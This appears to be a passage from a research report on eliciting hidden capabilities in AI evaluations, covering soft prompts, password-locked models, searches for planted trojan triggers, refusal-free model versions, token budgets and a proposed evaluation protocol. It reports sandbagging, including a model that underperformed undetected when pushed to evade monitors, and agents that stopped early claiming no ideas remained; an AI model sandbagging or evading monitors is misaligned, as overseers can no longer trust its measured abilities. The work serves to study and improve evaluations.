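The closest experiment is by Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, who used soft prompts to measure how accessible a skill is. For a model M, task data D and a target loss T (a limit on the model's prediction error), Nordby defines the distance to the skill as

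C(M, D, T) = min {n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T}

where L is the loss after training a soft prompt of n vectors. If one vector is enough, the skill is easy to reach. With a single vector, the loss of a small Pythia model on repeating one token fell from 19.8 to 0.16. A smaller one kept improving at predicting chess moves up to 1,024 vectors, but it still struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby takes this as a sign that the model had little hidden chess ability and that the soft prompt was mostly combining other parts of what it had learned.

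Nordby also tried to reverse the effects of chat training on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Chat training had made it slightly worse than the original model at predicting ordinary web text. With 64 trained vectors for each model, the difference in loss shrank by about two thirds, from 0.0245 to 0.0087. A trained input can undo part of what fine-tuning did, but chat training had only a small effect on loss to begin with, and it is not meant to hide a skill.

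### Searches for planted triggers

More evidence comes from research on trojans, also called backdoors, in which someone trains a model to give a chosen output after a secret trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organizers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, ten for each of 100 outputs. One trigger was the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap.", and its planted output was a computer command. Contestants knew all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

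The contest scored searches separately for producing the planted outputs and for matching the planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning search scored 0.987 out of 1 for the outputs but only 0.167 for the triggers. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the real ones by chance. So the search found strings that produced nearly all the planted outputs but were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences were.

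Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, whose team won one part of the contest, explain in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) why the planted triggers were so hard to recover. When they started a search at a planted trigger, it usually moved to a different string that made the output more likely. Only about a third of the triggers were better than every replacement the search tried. A search for the most effective string will therefore tend to move away from the other two thirds, even if it reaches them.

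They also noticed that knowing one trigger helped find strings for unrelated outputs, with searches that started from it sometimes needing only one to three steps. If locked skills behave similarly, knowing the password for one task could help an evaluator unlock another. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning unlocked subjects that had different passwords, which also suggests that separate locks have something in common.

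Other searches have recovered planted triggers. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports finding every trigger in a set of training models from TrojAI, a US government research program, and no candidates in clean models. But the program's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that detection methods easily overfit to the models used to develop them. It also lists distinguishing trojans from a model's natural weaknesses as one of the program's early challenges.

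### What a substitute string would mean

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the contest that existing searches may be unsuitable for reliable audits. That is fair if the auditor needs to know which trigger someone planted. But for measuring a capability, a substitute that produced the same performance on new questions would be as useful as the password. It would show what the model can do, even if the evaluator never learned who hid the skill or why.

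The contest was easier than a capability search in one important way, because the contestants knew the exact text they wanted. A string that unlocks a skill has to produce many different correct answers, including answers the searcher didn't use to find it. Bhargava and colleagues, and Cherepanova and Zou, found that searches can often force a chosen output from ordinary models too, so some of the substitute strings might have worked even if nobody had planted a trigger.

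An experiment on a password-locked model could test this. Researchers could search for strings using some of the questions and measure recovery on the rest. They could then repeat the search on a copy of the model trained to give weak answers both with and without the password. If the same amount of searching raised the locked model's score much more than the copy's, the string probably unlocked the hidden ability. Similar gains on both would suggest that the search was supplying the ability, exploiting the test or bringing out something the original model already knew. The readable prompts used as a baseline should include worked examples, since these opened the two Mistral locks.

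### How planted locks differ from natural failures

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may follow one simple rule, while a naturally hidden skill could depend on context in much more complicated ways. The locked model has also just been trained to give strong answers, which may make the skill easier to recover than it would be in an ordinary model and make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. They consider their models a poor fit for testing prompt-based elicitation because they made no special effort to protect the locks against it.

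Taylor and colleagues add that training a model directly to underperform is more like a developer trying to deceive evaluators than an accident of training. Accidental sandbagging could be easier to detect, for example if the model writes down its reasons. A model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal could be harder to unlock if it adapts to the evaluators' methods. The paper's results come from ten models and one team of investigators, so they can't support a general estimate of how often detection succeeds.

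Mistral Large is closer to a natural failure because no one trained it to underperform. Even so, a readable note caused the problem, and an evaluator could have removed it, so no unreadable string was required. The same is true of the models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

A password-locked model is certain to have a short prompt that brings out the hidden skill, which evaluators can't assume of an ordinary model. Evaluators can therefore use locked models to test whether a search finds such a prompt when one exists. If searches often failed on locked models, a failed search on an ordinary model would be weak evidence that it lacks the skill. If they usually succeeded, a failure would be stronger evidence, but only to the extent that naturally hidden skills are as easy to bring out as those hidden on purpose.

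## How dangerous-capability evaluations bring out performance today

Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model has a hidden skill, so evaluators have to decide how hard to look for one. In their dangerous-capability evaluations, the largest developers give models tools, long budgets and repeated attempts, and some tests use versions of the model that don't refuse requests. In many academic papers, evaluators do little more than write a plain instruction, run the test and record the score, which is the procedure that the worry about unreadable prompts assumes. An unreadable string could change a safety decision only if it improved on the performance that the developers' methods already bring out.

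It would also have to add enough. Suppose an evaluation reports a score S, the elicitation gap is G, and a score of τ would trigger stronger safeguards. The gap leads to a wrong decision only if

S < τ ≤ S + G

If a model scores 62% and the threshold is 70%, underestimating its performance by 10 points changes whether it reaches the threshold, but underestimating it by 4 points does not. Real thresholds are rarely single numbers. Google, for example, defines "Critical Capability Levels" as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations, and uses a broader risk assessment to judge whether a model has reached one. Even so, an underestimate does the most damage when a model is just below a threshold.

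### What eight developers reported

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, compared the elicitation methods that eight developers had reported by November 2025. It found no reported methods for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3-Max. These companies may have done more than they published, but without a description of the methods, outsiders can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks a capability or that the test failed to bring it out. This matters most for Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6, because anyone can download their weights and fine-tune them or run gradient-guided searches.

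The other three developers reported a range of methods. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and "deception" refers to tests of whether a model could secretly work against its developers.

| Technique | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | CBRN | tests not specified | CBRN, cyber |
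| Repeated attempts | 5 in virology | 12 in cyber, several in AI research | 10–50 in cyber, 50 in deception |
| Scaffolds | cyber | tests not specified | cyber, AI research, deception |
| Tools | CBRN, cyber | cyber | cyber |
| Flexible budgets or longer reasoning | CBRN, cyber, alignment | not listed | time budgets in AI research |
| Versions without refusals | CBRN | tests not specified | not listed |
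| Fine-tuning on the tested task | not listed | unclear | not listed |
| Automatic prompt optimization | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Unreadable strings or soft prompts | not listed | not listed | not listed |

As far as this comparison shows, evaluators relied on readable prompts, but prompts were only a small part of their elicitation. Anthropic's prompt engineering involved analyzing failures and revising the prompts in response. GEPA automates this process.

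The fine-tuning entry for OpenAI is unclear because the company reported "custom post-training" and gave versions without refusals as an example. Those versions had extra training to comply with requests, whereas the password-locked models were unlocked by training on good demonstrations. A developer can therefore fine-tune its model for an evaluation without doing the kind of fine-tuning that would reveal a suppressed skill.

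A companion table, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), describes one set of eight cyber challenges that cover reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and avoiding detection. The model can run shell commands and Python programs. A five-token string made up a noticeable part of the input on the news task, but in a cyber challenge, thousands of tokens of commands and error messages would soon follow it.

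### What repeated attempts can recover

Developers often count a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@k. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 12 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 39% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 99% |
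| 14% | 53% | 84% | over 99% |

Suppose a string raises a model's chance of success per attempt from 10% to 14%, a gain of 4 points. Over 12 attempts, the gain in the chance of at least one success is 12 points, but over 50 it almost disappears because the model nearly always succeeds at least once without the string. If the string instead raises the chance per attempt from zero to 1%, the gain over 50 attempts is 39 points. With enough attempts, a better prompt becomes redundant on tasks the model sometimes solves but more valuable on tasks it would otherwise never solve.

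In practice, repeated attempts at a task aren't independent. A model that solves 10% of tasks on one attempt might solve every task one time in ten, or it might always solve the same tenth and never the rest. In the second case, more attempts add nothing. If the model fails because it takes the same wrong approach every time, something has to change that approach. An unreadable string could do so in principle, but so could a hint in English or a different scaffold.

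A high pass@k score doesn't always mean that the model is useful to an attacker. An attacker can usually see which of 50 attempts to attack a computer system worked, but may have no way to tell which of 50 conflicting laboratory protocols is right.

Evaluators can also divide a fixed amount of time into many short attempts or fewer long ones. For machine-learning research, Google DeepMind reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, each set totaling about 32 hours.

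### Versions that don't refuse

Refusals can make a capable model look incapable. If a model can answer a share p of the questions but refuses a share r of them at random, it scores

S = p(1 − r)

A model that could answer 80% of the questions but refuses half of them scores 40%. If evaluators test a string on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, they can rule out the possibility that the string raises the score by reducing refusals.

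*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards estimate what people could do with the model if they stole the weights or the safeguards failed. Results with them indicate how much protection the safeguards provide. A low score from a safeguarded model could mean that it lacks the ability or that it refused to show it. Releasing the weights may be reasonable in the first case but would be reckless in the second, because fine-tuning can remove refusals.

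Removing refusals doesn't guarantee a model's best performance. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts or new scaffolds can sometimes improve performance further, so even tests without safeguards provide only a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

A review of practice at the time found that few developers reported dangerous-capability results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Google published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, while Anthropic used "low-refusal" versions of Claude without specifying how often they still refused. Meta described its CBRN results for Llama 3.1 in one sentence, and in its cyber tests, models that supposedly had no guardrails kept refusing. Alibaba and DeepSeek gave no details of either kind of evaluation.

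Independent evaluators had the strongest incentive to find hidden capabilities, but they mostly tested safeguarded models through the developers' services. Bowen and colleagues give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and UK AISI as examples. This kind of access also excludes gradient-guided searches and soft prompts, which need the model's internals, so evaluators at the time often couldn't use the methods most likely to find a hidden capability.

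Anthropic has since given outside evaluators better access. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, they test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

Better elicitation doesn't always make an evaluation conclusive. In a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. A higher score, from any kind of prompt, would not have made the result easier to interpret.

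### Results for the 2026 models

Underestimation now matters less for some dangerous capabilities because models have already crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A higher cyber score can't change that classification, although it might affect how much protection OpenAI considers sufficient. Before the release, OpenAI had planned to restrict access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

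The biological assessment of Mythos 5.1 leaves more room for error. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Better elicitation could overturn only the second conclusion.

Anthropic had expert teams use the next version, Mythos 5.2, on two planning exercises, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Twenty-seven of the 32 participants judged that they couldn't have finished within the 16-hour limit without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above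 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

In an exercise like this, the participants do much of the elicitation. They can rephrase a question, notice a bad answer and ask again, so the result depends less on the wording of any single prompt. The teams also had trouble with tools and with the products they used to access the model, so the exercise may have underestimated the model for reasons that better software would fix. Anthropic attributed another weakness to the model itself, which tended to misjudge which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

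Mowshowitz expects that somebody will eventually find a way around such weaknesses, and doubts that this kind of exercise will reveal that workaround in advance. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have crossed the next threshold. Without a value for τ, outsiders can't work out how large an elicitation gap would have to be to matter.

The developers' 2026 documents also cover deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected. This was an adversarial test, so it doesn't show that Astra does this on its own. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on sandbagging in its CBRN assessment. Its separate sections on elicitation in general, in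 cybersecurity and in harmful manipulation together take up about three of the report's more than ninety pages.

The summaries of Anthropic's and OpenAI's September cards don't mention searching for unreadable strings or training soft prompts to raise capability scores, though a summary would rarely include such detail. OpenAI does use automated attackers to test its models' refusals, so it already has some of the tools for a prompt search.

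### Limits on computation

An evaluation can also miss a capability by stopping too soon. Agents use tokens to read files, run commands and correct mistakes, and most evaluations limit how many they can use. In early 2026, UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that recent models had higher success rates on cyber tasks when given larger token budgets, and that evaluators need large budgets to understand what these models can do.

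A later AISI analysis found that raising the usual limits changes models' scores, the difficulty of the tasks they solve, and how fast they seem to be improving. Suppose an older model solves 30% of tasks with a million tokens and 32% with ten million, while a newer one solves 40% and 60%. Raising the limit increases the newer model's lead from 10 points to 28, so an evaluator who kept the lower limit would underestimate both the newer model and the rate of progress.

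This makes computation a strong confounder for any test of unreadable prompts. A string that makes an agent work more efficiently could raise its score under a small compute budget and have no effect under a large one. Some prompts probably helped on GPQA in a similar way, by keeping the answers within 256 tokens. A string that steers an agent toward a slow but reliable method might instead help only when the budget is large.

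More computation can also inflate a score, since an agent with more time may have more opportunities to find a shortcut. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators who raise the limit therefore need to examine how the agent solved the additional tasks. Cost also limits testing, and AISI has tried to reduce it with a tool that keeps running tests where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough.

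### Agents that stop too early

A large budget helps only if the agent uses it. In experiments from June 2026, the task was itself a kind of prompt search. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produce poems that a hidden judge would score highly. The agent could send up to a fixed number of poems to the judge and see their scores. The larger this budget, the smaller the share of it the agent used before submitting its final prompt.

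The experimenters tried several remedies. In a note, they told the agent that the task was learnable, that a prompt with near-perfect scores existed, and that a score of about 4 was far below what was possible, and they advised it to keep trying different hypotheses. They also used handoffs, in which a fresh agent took over with a summary and all the files whenever an agent submitted its prompt. Together, the note and the handoffs roughly doubled the final score at every budget.

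With GPT-5.5 as the agent and a budget of 1,000 poems, adding only the part of the note about what was possible raised the normalized score from 0.133 to 0.412. The note made agents use their judged poems more effectively rather than use more of them. A long instruction to really try had no benefit.

Some ways of forcing agents to continue also failed. When agents had to use 95% of the budget before they could finish, they used up the rest by running very large batches of tests on prompts they already had. When the software kept sending them back to work harder, agents in 13 of 15 runs said they had run out of useful ideas, although these runs had more than half their budget left on average.

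The note is a reasonable prompt under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition. It reveals that success is possible, which can be valuable information, but nothing about what the judge likes. An agent in a dangerous-capability evaluation could likewise give up on a task it can do, and a few sentences of English might prevent that. The effect may differ in size there, because these experiments covered only five hidden judges and a task that has little in common with cyberattacks or biology.

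### Outdated models in academic papers

A different problem with academic evaluations is that they usually test models weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models between January 2022 and April 2026. To compare the models, it used Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the model was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag grew by about 4 points a year.

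The size of this gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, and most papers don't give a date, so the audit had to estimate the missing ones. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and whose model had a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful in other ways too, so neither figure is clearly the right one for the whole literature. By either figure, the model tested in the typical paper was behind the frontier.

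Missing details about the set-up are easier to measure. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off, and only 2.2% did so in the abstract. This omission can matter a lot, since written reasoning doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition problems in Greenblatt's filler-token experiments. About half of all abstracts presented their findings as being about "AI" in general.

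*Frontier Lag* also illustrates how small losses can add up. If nine independent choices each preserve 95% of a model's performance, the combined result is

0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63

If each preserves 90%, the result is 39%. An old, poorly equipped set-up might retain only 12% of the best system's performance, according to the audit's calculation from published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

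That figure mixes the effects of weak elicitation with those of switching models. The largest single loss, 47%, comes from a comparison that changes the scaffold but also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The loss from removing tools likewise includes a switch to GPT-4o. The calculation also assumes that the losses are independent, although a better scaffold may partly make up for a weaker prompt. The figure is most useful as a warning that several modest shortcomings can add up to a large underestimate.

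*Frontier Lag* cites METR's finding that, for agents on certain tasks, differences in elicitation affected performance much more than differences between model versions. But the audit's main results are about academic papers in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They explain why published papers can give an outdated picture of AI, and don't estimate the gap in developers' own dangerous-capability evaluations.

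### Comparing the gaps

An older way to express an elicitation gap is in terms of training compute, as with the factor of 5 to 20 in UK AISI's protocol from July 2025. If elicitation is worth a factor of g, a model trained with compute C satisfies

S with elicitation, at compute C = S without elicitation, at compute gC

If ten times more training compute adds 20 points on a test, factors of 5 and 20 add 14 and 26 points. A gain of 4 points, PromptQuine's average over the best readable prompts with four examples per class, would correspond to a factor of about 1.6. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because the 20 points are an assumption and the tests are quite different. The AISI estimate also predates the institute's 2026 results on larger token budgets, so it shouldn't serve as a limit on what elicitation can add to current agents.

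The evidence on what happens when evaluators leave something out varies in strength:

| What evaluators leave out | Largest effect known so far | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Large token budgets | higher success rates, harder tasks solved | cyber tasks |
| Written reasoning | score doubled | competition mathematics |
| A note that success is possible, and fresh agents | score roughly doubled | learning a hidden judge's taste |
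| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | most of the hidden performance recovered | password-locked models |
| Unreadable strings | +4 points on average over the best readable prompts | text classification with Llama 3 |

Only the result on token budgets comes directly from tests of a dangerous capability. Reasoning, encouragement and fresh agents have large enough effects in other tests that evaluators have good reason to expect them in dangerous-capability tests too. Fine-tuning has restored skills that researchers had hidden on purpose, but nobody has shown how often ordinary models have skills that only fine-tuning would reveal. There seems to be no published test of whether unreadable strings or soft prompts improve performance when a model already has tools, reasoning and repeated attempts.

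Cost may be one reason. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens. If each attempt at an agent task used a million input tokens, GEPA's 1,800 to 7,100 runs would cost roughly $14,000 to $57,000, PromptQuine's 320,000 attempts on a four-class task about $2.6 million, and RLPrompt's 12 million attempts $96 million. These estimates exclude discounts and output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. A developer pays less to run its own model, but the ratio between the methods stays the same.

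A shortage of tasks is an equally serious obstacle, because evaluators must keep some tasks out of the search. If they split eight cyber challenges in half, one more success on the held-out half raises the score by 25 percentage points, and the four challenges used in the search are far too few for evaluators to tell a useful string from a lucky one.

The claim that unreadable prompts would raise current dangerous-capability scores has not been tested. The results on ordinary tasks make a large general gain unlikely, since the advantage over readable prompts was mostly small and shrank further when the model could make repeated attempts. These results are weaker evidence about tasks on which an agent always fails in the same way. On those tasks, even an unreadable prompt that worked once in a hundred attempts could change the result, as could an untried readable prompt.

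## Elicitation protocols that would cover unreadable strings

To find out whether unreadable strings matter for dangerous capabilities, evaluators could add a string search to the tests they already run. Published guidance covers much of what they would need, such as strong prompts, fine-tuning and a separate set of tasks for the final score. It doesn't cover the string search itself, and it gives little help deciding how much searching is enough.

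### What published guidance asks for

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) offers a template for arguing that an AI system lacks dangerous cyber abilities. It treats following outside guidelines, such as METR's, as indirect evidence of adequate elicitation. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators improve the model's setup on development tasks, run it on separate test tasks, and sort its failures into "spurious", "real" and "tradeoff".

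A failure is spurious if it has little to do with the model's ability and one simple fix works on almost every kind of task. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or an agent may submit its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left. Evaluators can fix spurious failures even during the final test. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce real failures on the development tasks but must accept any that remain in the final test. A failure is a tradeoff if an easy fix for one kind of task may do harm on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on long tasks, but telling it to check less may cause mistakes on other tasks.

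A gain from a task-specific string fits none of these categories cleanly. Suppose a string raises a model's success on programming tasks from 20% to 35% but does nothing on other tasks. The failures looked real until the search found a fix, and they now look spurious because the fix takes only a few tokens. But an attentive person without special expertise should be able to recognize a spurious failure, and its fix should carry over to other tasks. Neither is true here. "Tradeoff" comes closest, because the string helps on only some tasks. However, tradeoffs follow a visible pattern, such as too much checking, and are easy to correct in any one case. The string may have taken thousands of scored attempts to find, and it doesn't show what the model was doing wrong.

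The classification of failures that a string can fix matters because METR lets evaluators repair both spurious failures and tradeoffs during the final test. If these failures counted as either, evaluators could search for a new string for every failed test task until one happened to work. It is safer to treat them as real, search only on the development tasks, and accept whatever still fails in the final test. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that the categories behave as described.

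UK AISI's 2025 checklist focuses more on how to run an elicitation experiment. It includes an appropriate baseline, a pilot study, and precautions against test data leaking into tuning. Researchers at the institute also report negative results so colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The published summary doesn't mention unreadable strings, but it recommends trying every prompting technique that could improve performance.

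*Best Practice* (July 2026) gives the most specific instructions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, wrote it for outside evaluators. It recommends dividing a test's tasks into three separate sets: 2 to 5 tasks for exploring the model's behavior, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. Evaluators can revise prompts by hand or have a language model do it, and should record every change and its effect. The guidance mainly covers tests with automatic scoring, and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

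The International Network also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. In the GPQA experiment with mostly gibberish prompts, this check would have shown how far the simple prompts' scores fell below Qwen's reported score.

Much of this guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced the draft in January and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's voluntary guidelines cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing the results, for both language models and agents.

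The EU's requirements are broader. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), signatories commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art. Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools, scaffolds and computation as ways to do this. Their elicitation must at least match the abilities of people likely to misuse the model and the conditions in which the developers expect customers to use it. Signing is optional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

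METR's advice on elicitation, the network's guidance and the Code's appendix on evaluations do not mention unreadable strings. But the Code's standard is "state of the art", which can change without anyone rewriting the Code. If researchers showed that searching for such strings improves the best evaluations of current models, the standard would arguably include those searches.

### A protocol that adds the missing steps

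The protocol below combines published recommendations with steps inferred from the research on prompt search. No organization has published or tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Basis | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Build a strong readable baseline | published: METR, UK AISI | answers |
| 2. Optimize readable prompts automatically | published: International Network | answers |
| 3. Test random strings and search for better ones | inferred | answers; probabilities or gradients for some methods |
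| 4. Train short soft prompts | inferred | gradients |
| 5. Fine-tune on a small sample of good solutions | published: METR, EU Code | fine-tuning |
| 6. Score the finalists once on held-out tasks | published: International Network | as in the steps above |
| 7. Report the budget, the failures and the final scores | published in part: METR, International Network | none |

Before they begin, evaluators should write down the budget for each step, the main comparison they will make, and the result that would change a safety decision. Otherwise they could extend the search or cut it short to get the score they want.

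The baseline should include everything the evaluators would use if they didn't know about unreadable strings. For an agent, that means tools, written reasoning, a large token budget, and perhaps a note that the task is possible. For a test that requires an immediate answer, it means worked examples and prompts that repeat the question. In step 2, the evaluators improve the instructions with an optimizer such as GEPA.

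In step 3, evaluators should add the strings to the best readable set-up, since the aim is to find out whether they improve on it. Evaluators first try random strings of a fixed length, then search for better strings of the same length. If they have the model's weights and some correct solutions, they can screen a string by calculating how probable it makes those solutions. This takes one pass through the model per solution, whereas having the model write a new solution takes one pass per token. A string might make a particular solution more likely without making the model better at solving problems, so evaluators also need to test the best strings by having the model attempt problems.

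Soft prompts help with interpreting a failed search. Every string of k tokens corresponds to k input vectors, so

max S(z) over strings of k tokens ≤ max S(v) over any k input vectors

where S is the score on the same tasks, with the prompt in the same position. If training k vectors brings no improvement, it is less likely that the search missed a good string of k tokens. This isn't proof, because training may also miss the best vectors. Keeping the soft prompt as short as the strings also limits how much it can teach the model, though it may still teach it something.

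Evaluators then use only the tuning tasks to choose one finalist from each step, and run each finalist once on the held-out tasks. The report should include the number of strings tried, the computation used, the searches that failed, and examples of tasks the model still couldn't do. *Safety case template for frontier AI* also recommends that independent reviewers read the report along with transcripts of individual runs. METR suggests that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that another team later try to prove them wrong.

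### A worked example with 92,000 attempts

Suppose a test consists of 1,000 harmless programming problems that software can grade. The evaluators use 5 problems for exploration, 595 for tuning and 400 for the final score. A training pass over one solution counts as one attempt. All the numbers in this example are assumptions.

| Step | Calculation | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | 20 prompts × 100 problems | 2,000 |
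| Readable search | 3 searches × 6,000 attempts | 18,000 |
| Random strings | 160 strings × 50 problems, then the best 20 × 500 problems | 18,000 |
| String search | 3 searches × 6,000 attempts | 18,000 |
| Soft prompts | 3 runs × 6,000 training passes | 18,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 3 runs × 200 solutions × 10 passes | 6,000 |
| Final score | 6 finalists × 400 problems × 5 attempts | 12,000 |
| Total | | 92,000 |

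At 3 cents per attempt, the protocol costs $2,760. If each attempt takes a minute and 100 can run at once, it takes about 15 hours. A developer could easily afford this, and so could many outside evaluators.

For an agent whose attempts each take an hour and cost $8, the same protocol would cost $736,000 and take 38 days with 100 attempts running at once. Evaluators could instead search on short, cheap problems that need the same skill, and add only the best string to the agent's prompt. Running the agent with and without that string on 50 tasks, five times each, would take 500 attempts and cost $4,000. This approach would miss any string that works only on long tasks, and 50 tasks are too few to detect a small gain.

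The string search in this example is also small. At 30 problems per string, 6,000 attempts cover 200 strings, while RLPrompt's search generated 192,000. A failed search would therefore be weak evidence that no good string exists. This is one reason for evaluators who have the weights to screen strings by the probability the model assigns to known solutions.

The final set is larger than the 200 to 300 problems that the International Network's rule of thumb would give. With that few problems, the margin of error for a comparison of two prompts would be 6 or 7 percentage points instead of about 5, if a quarter of the answers change. Even a 5-point margin is too wide to reliably detect a 4-point gain, such as PromptQuine's. Making five attempts per problem reduces the noise from the model's own randomness, but it can't make up for having too few problems. The International Network presents its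 percentages as a starting point and stresses the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets. The size of the final set matters just as much in a search for small gains.

Suppose the best readable set-up and the best random string both score 61%, the searched string 64%, and the fine-tuned model 68%. The searched string's 3-point gain could be due to chance, and the fine-tuned model did better, so the evaluators would base their decision on 68%. If the searched string had scored 75%, they would have reason to think that fine-tuning had failed to elicit some of the model's capability, and should repeat the comparison on new problems.

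### Whether fine-tuning makes the string search unnecessary

The main objection to this protocol is that fine-tuning can change a model in ways no prompt can, so it already reveals anything a string could bring out. If fine-tuning always did at least as well, evaluators could skip steps 3 and 4 and use the fine-tuned score as an upper bound.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers compared changes to the model with several kinds of optimized and handwritten prompts on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all trained to suppress dangerous biological knowledge. On 64 of them, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much of that knowledge as the best prompt. The same was true of 60 versions in a separate check with prompting methods that UK AISI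 had kept from most of the team. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve. However, they observed this pattern only in versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, and it had exceptions.

The pattern also reversed on the original model, whose knowledge nobody had suppressed. It scored 70% without help, 71% with the best change to its weights or activations, and 75% with the best prompt. Prompting may have done better because the prompt searches used sample questions from the test, while fine-tuning used other text. The best prompt may also have been readable, so the 5-point gain didn't necessarily come from an unreadable string. Still, a bound found on suppressed models may not hold for ordinary ones.

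Part of the disagreement comes from confusing what fine-tuning could do with what a particular training run does. If evaluators already had a string that worked, they could collect the model's answers with it and train the model to give similar answers without it. Some set of weights would then probably match the string's effect. But evaluators who don't know the string have to train on other examples, which may not lead to the same behavior.

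Evaluators can't get the bound if they can't fine-tune the model. The bound is unreliable if they have no good solutions to train on, as Greenblatt and colleagues found with demonstrations from a weaker model. Even expert demonstrations can be a poor guide if the model works best in a way no person would, such as testing its code after every tiny change. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations but can't help on tasks where the model never succeeds.

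Training on the wrong tasks can also make the bound fail. That may be why worked examples in the prompt far outperformed fine-tuning on the locked Mistral models that Niyigaba and colleagues tested.

METR suggests testing an elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, and evaluators could use such a test to decide how far to trust fine-tuning. If the procedure restores nearly all the hidden performance using the demonstrations evaluators have, a string search is a lower priority. If it often falls short, evaluators need the search or a larger safety margin. In either case, it makes sense to fine-tune before running an expensive string search, because if the fine-tuned model has already crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, a search can't change that decision.

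### What outside evaluators can run

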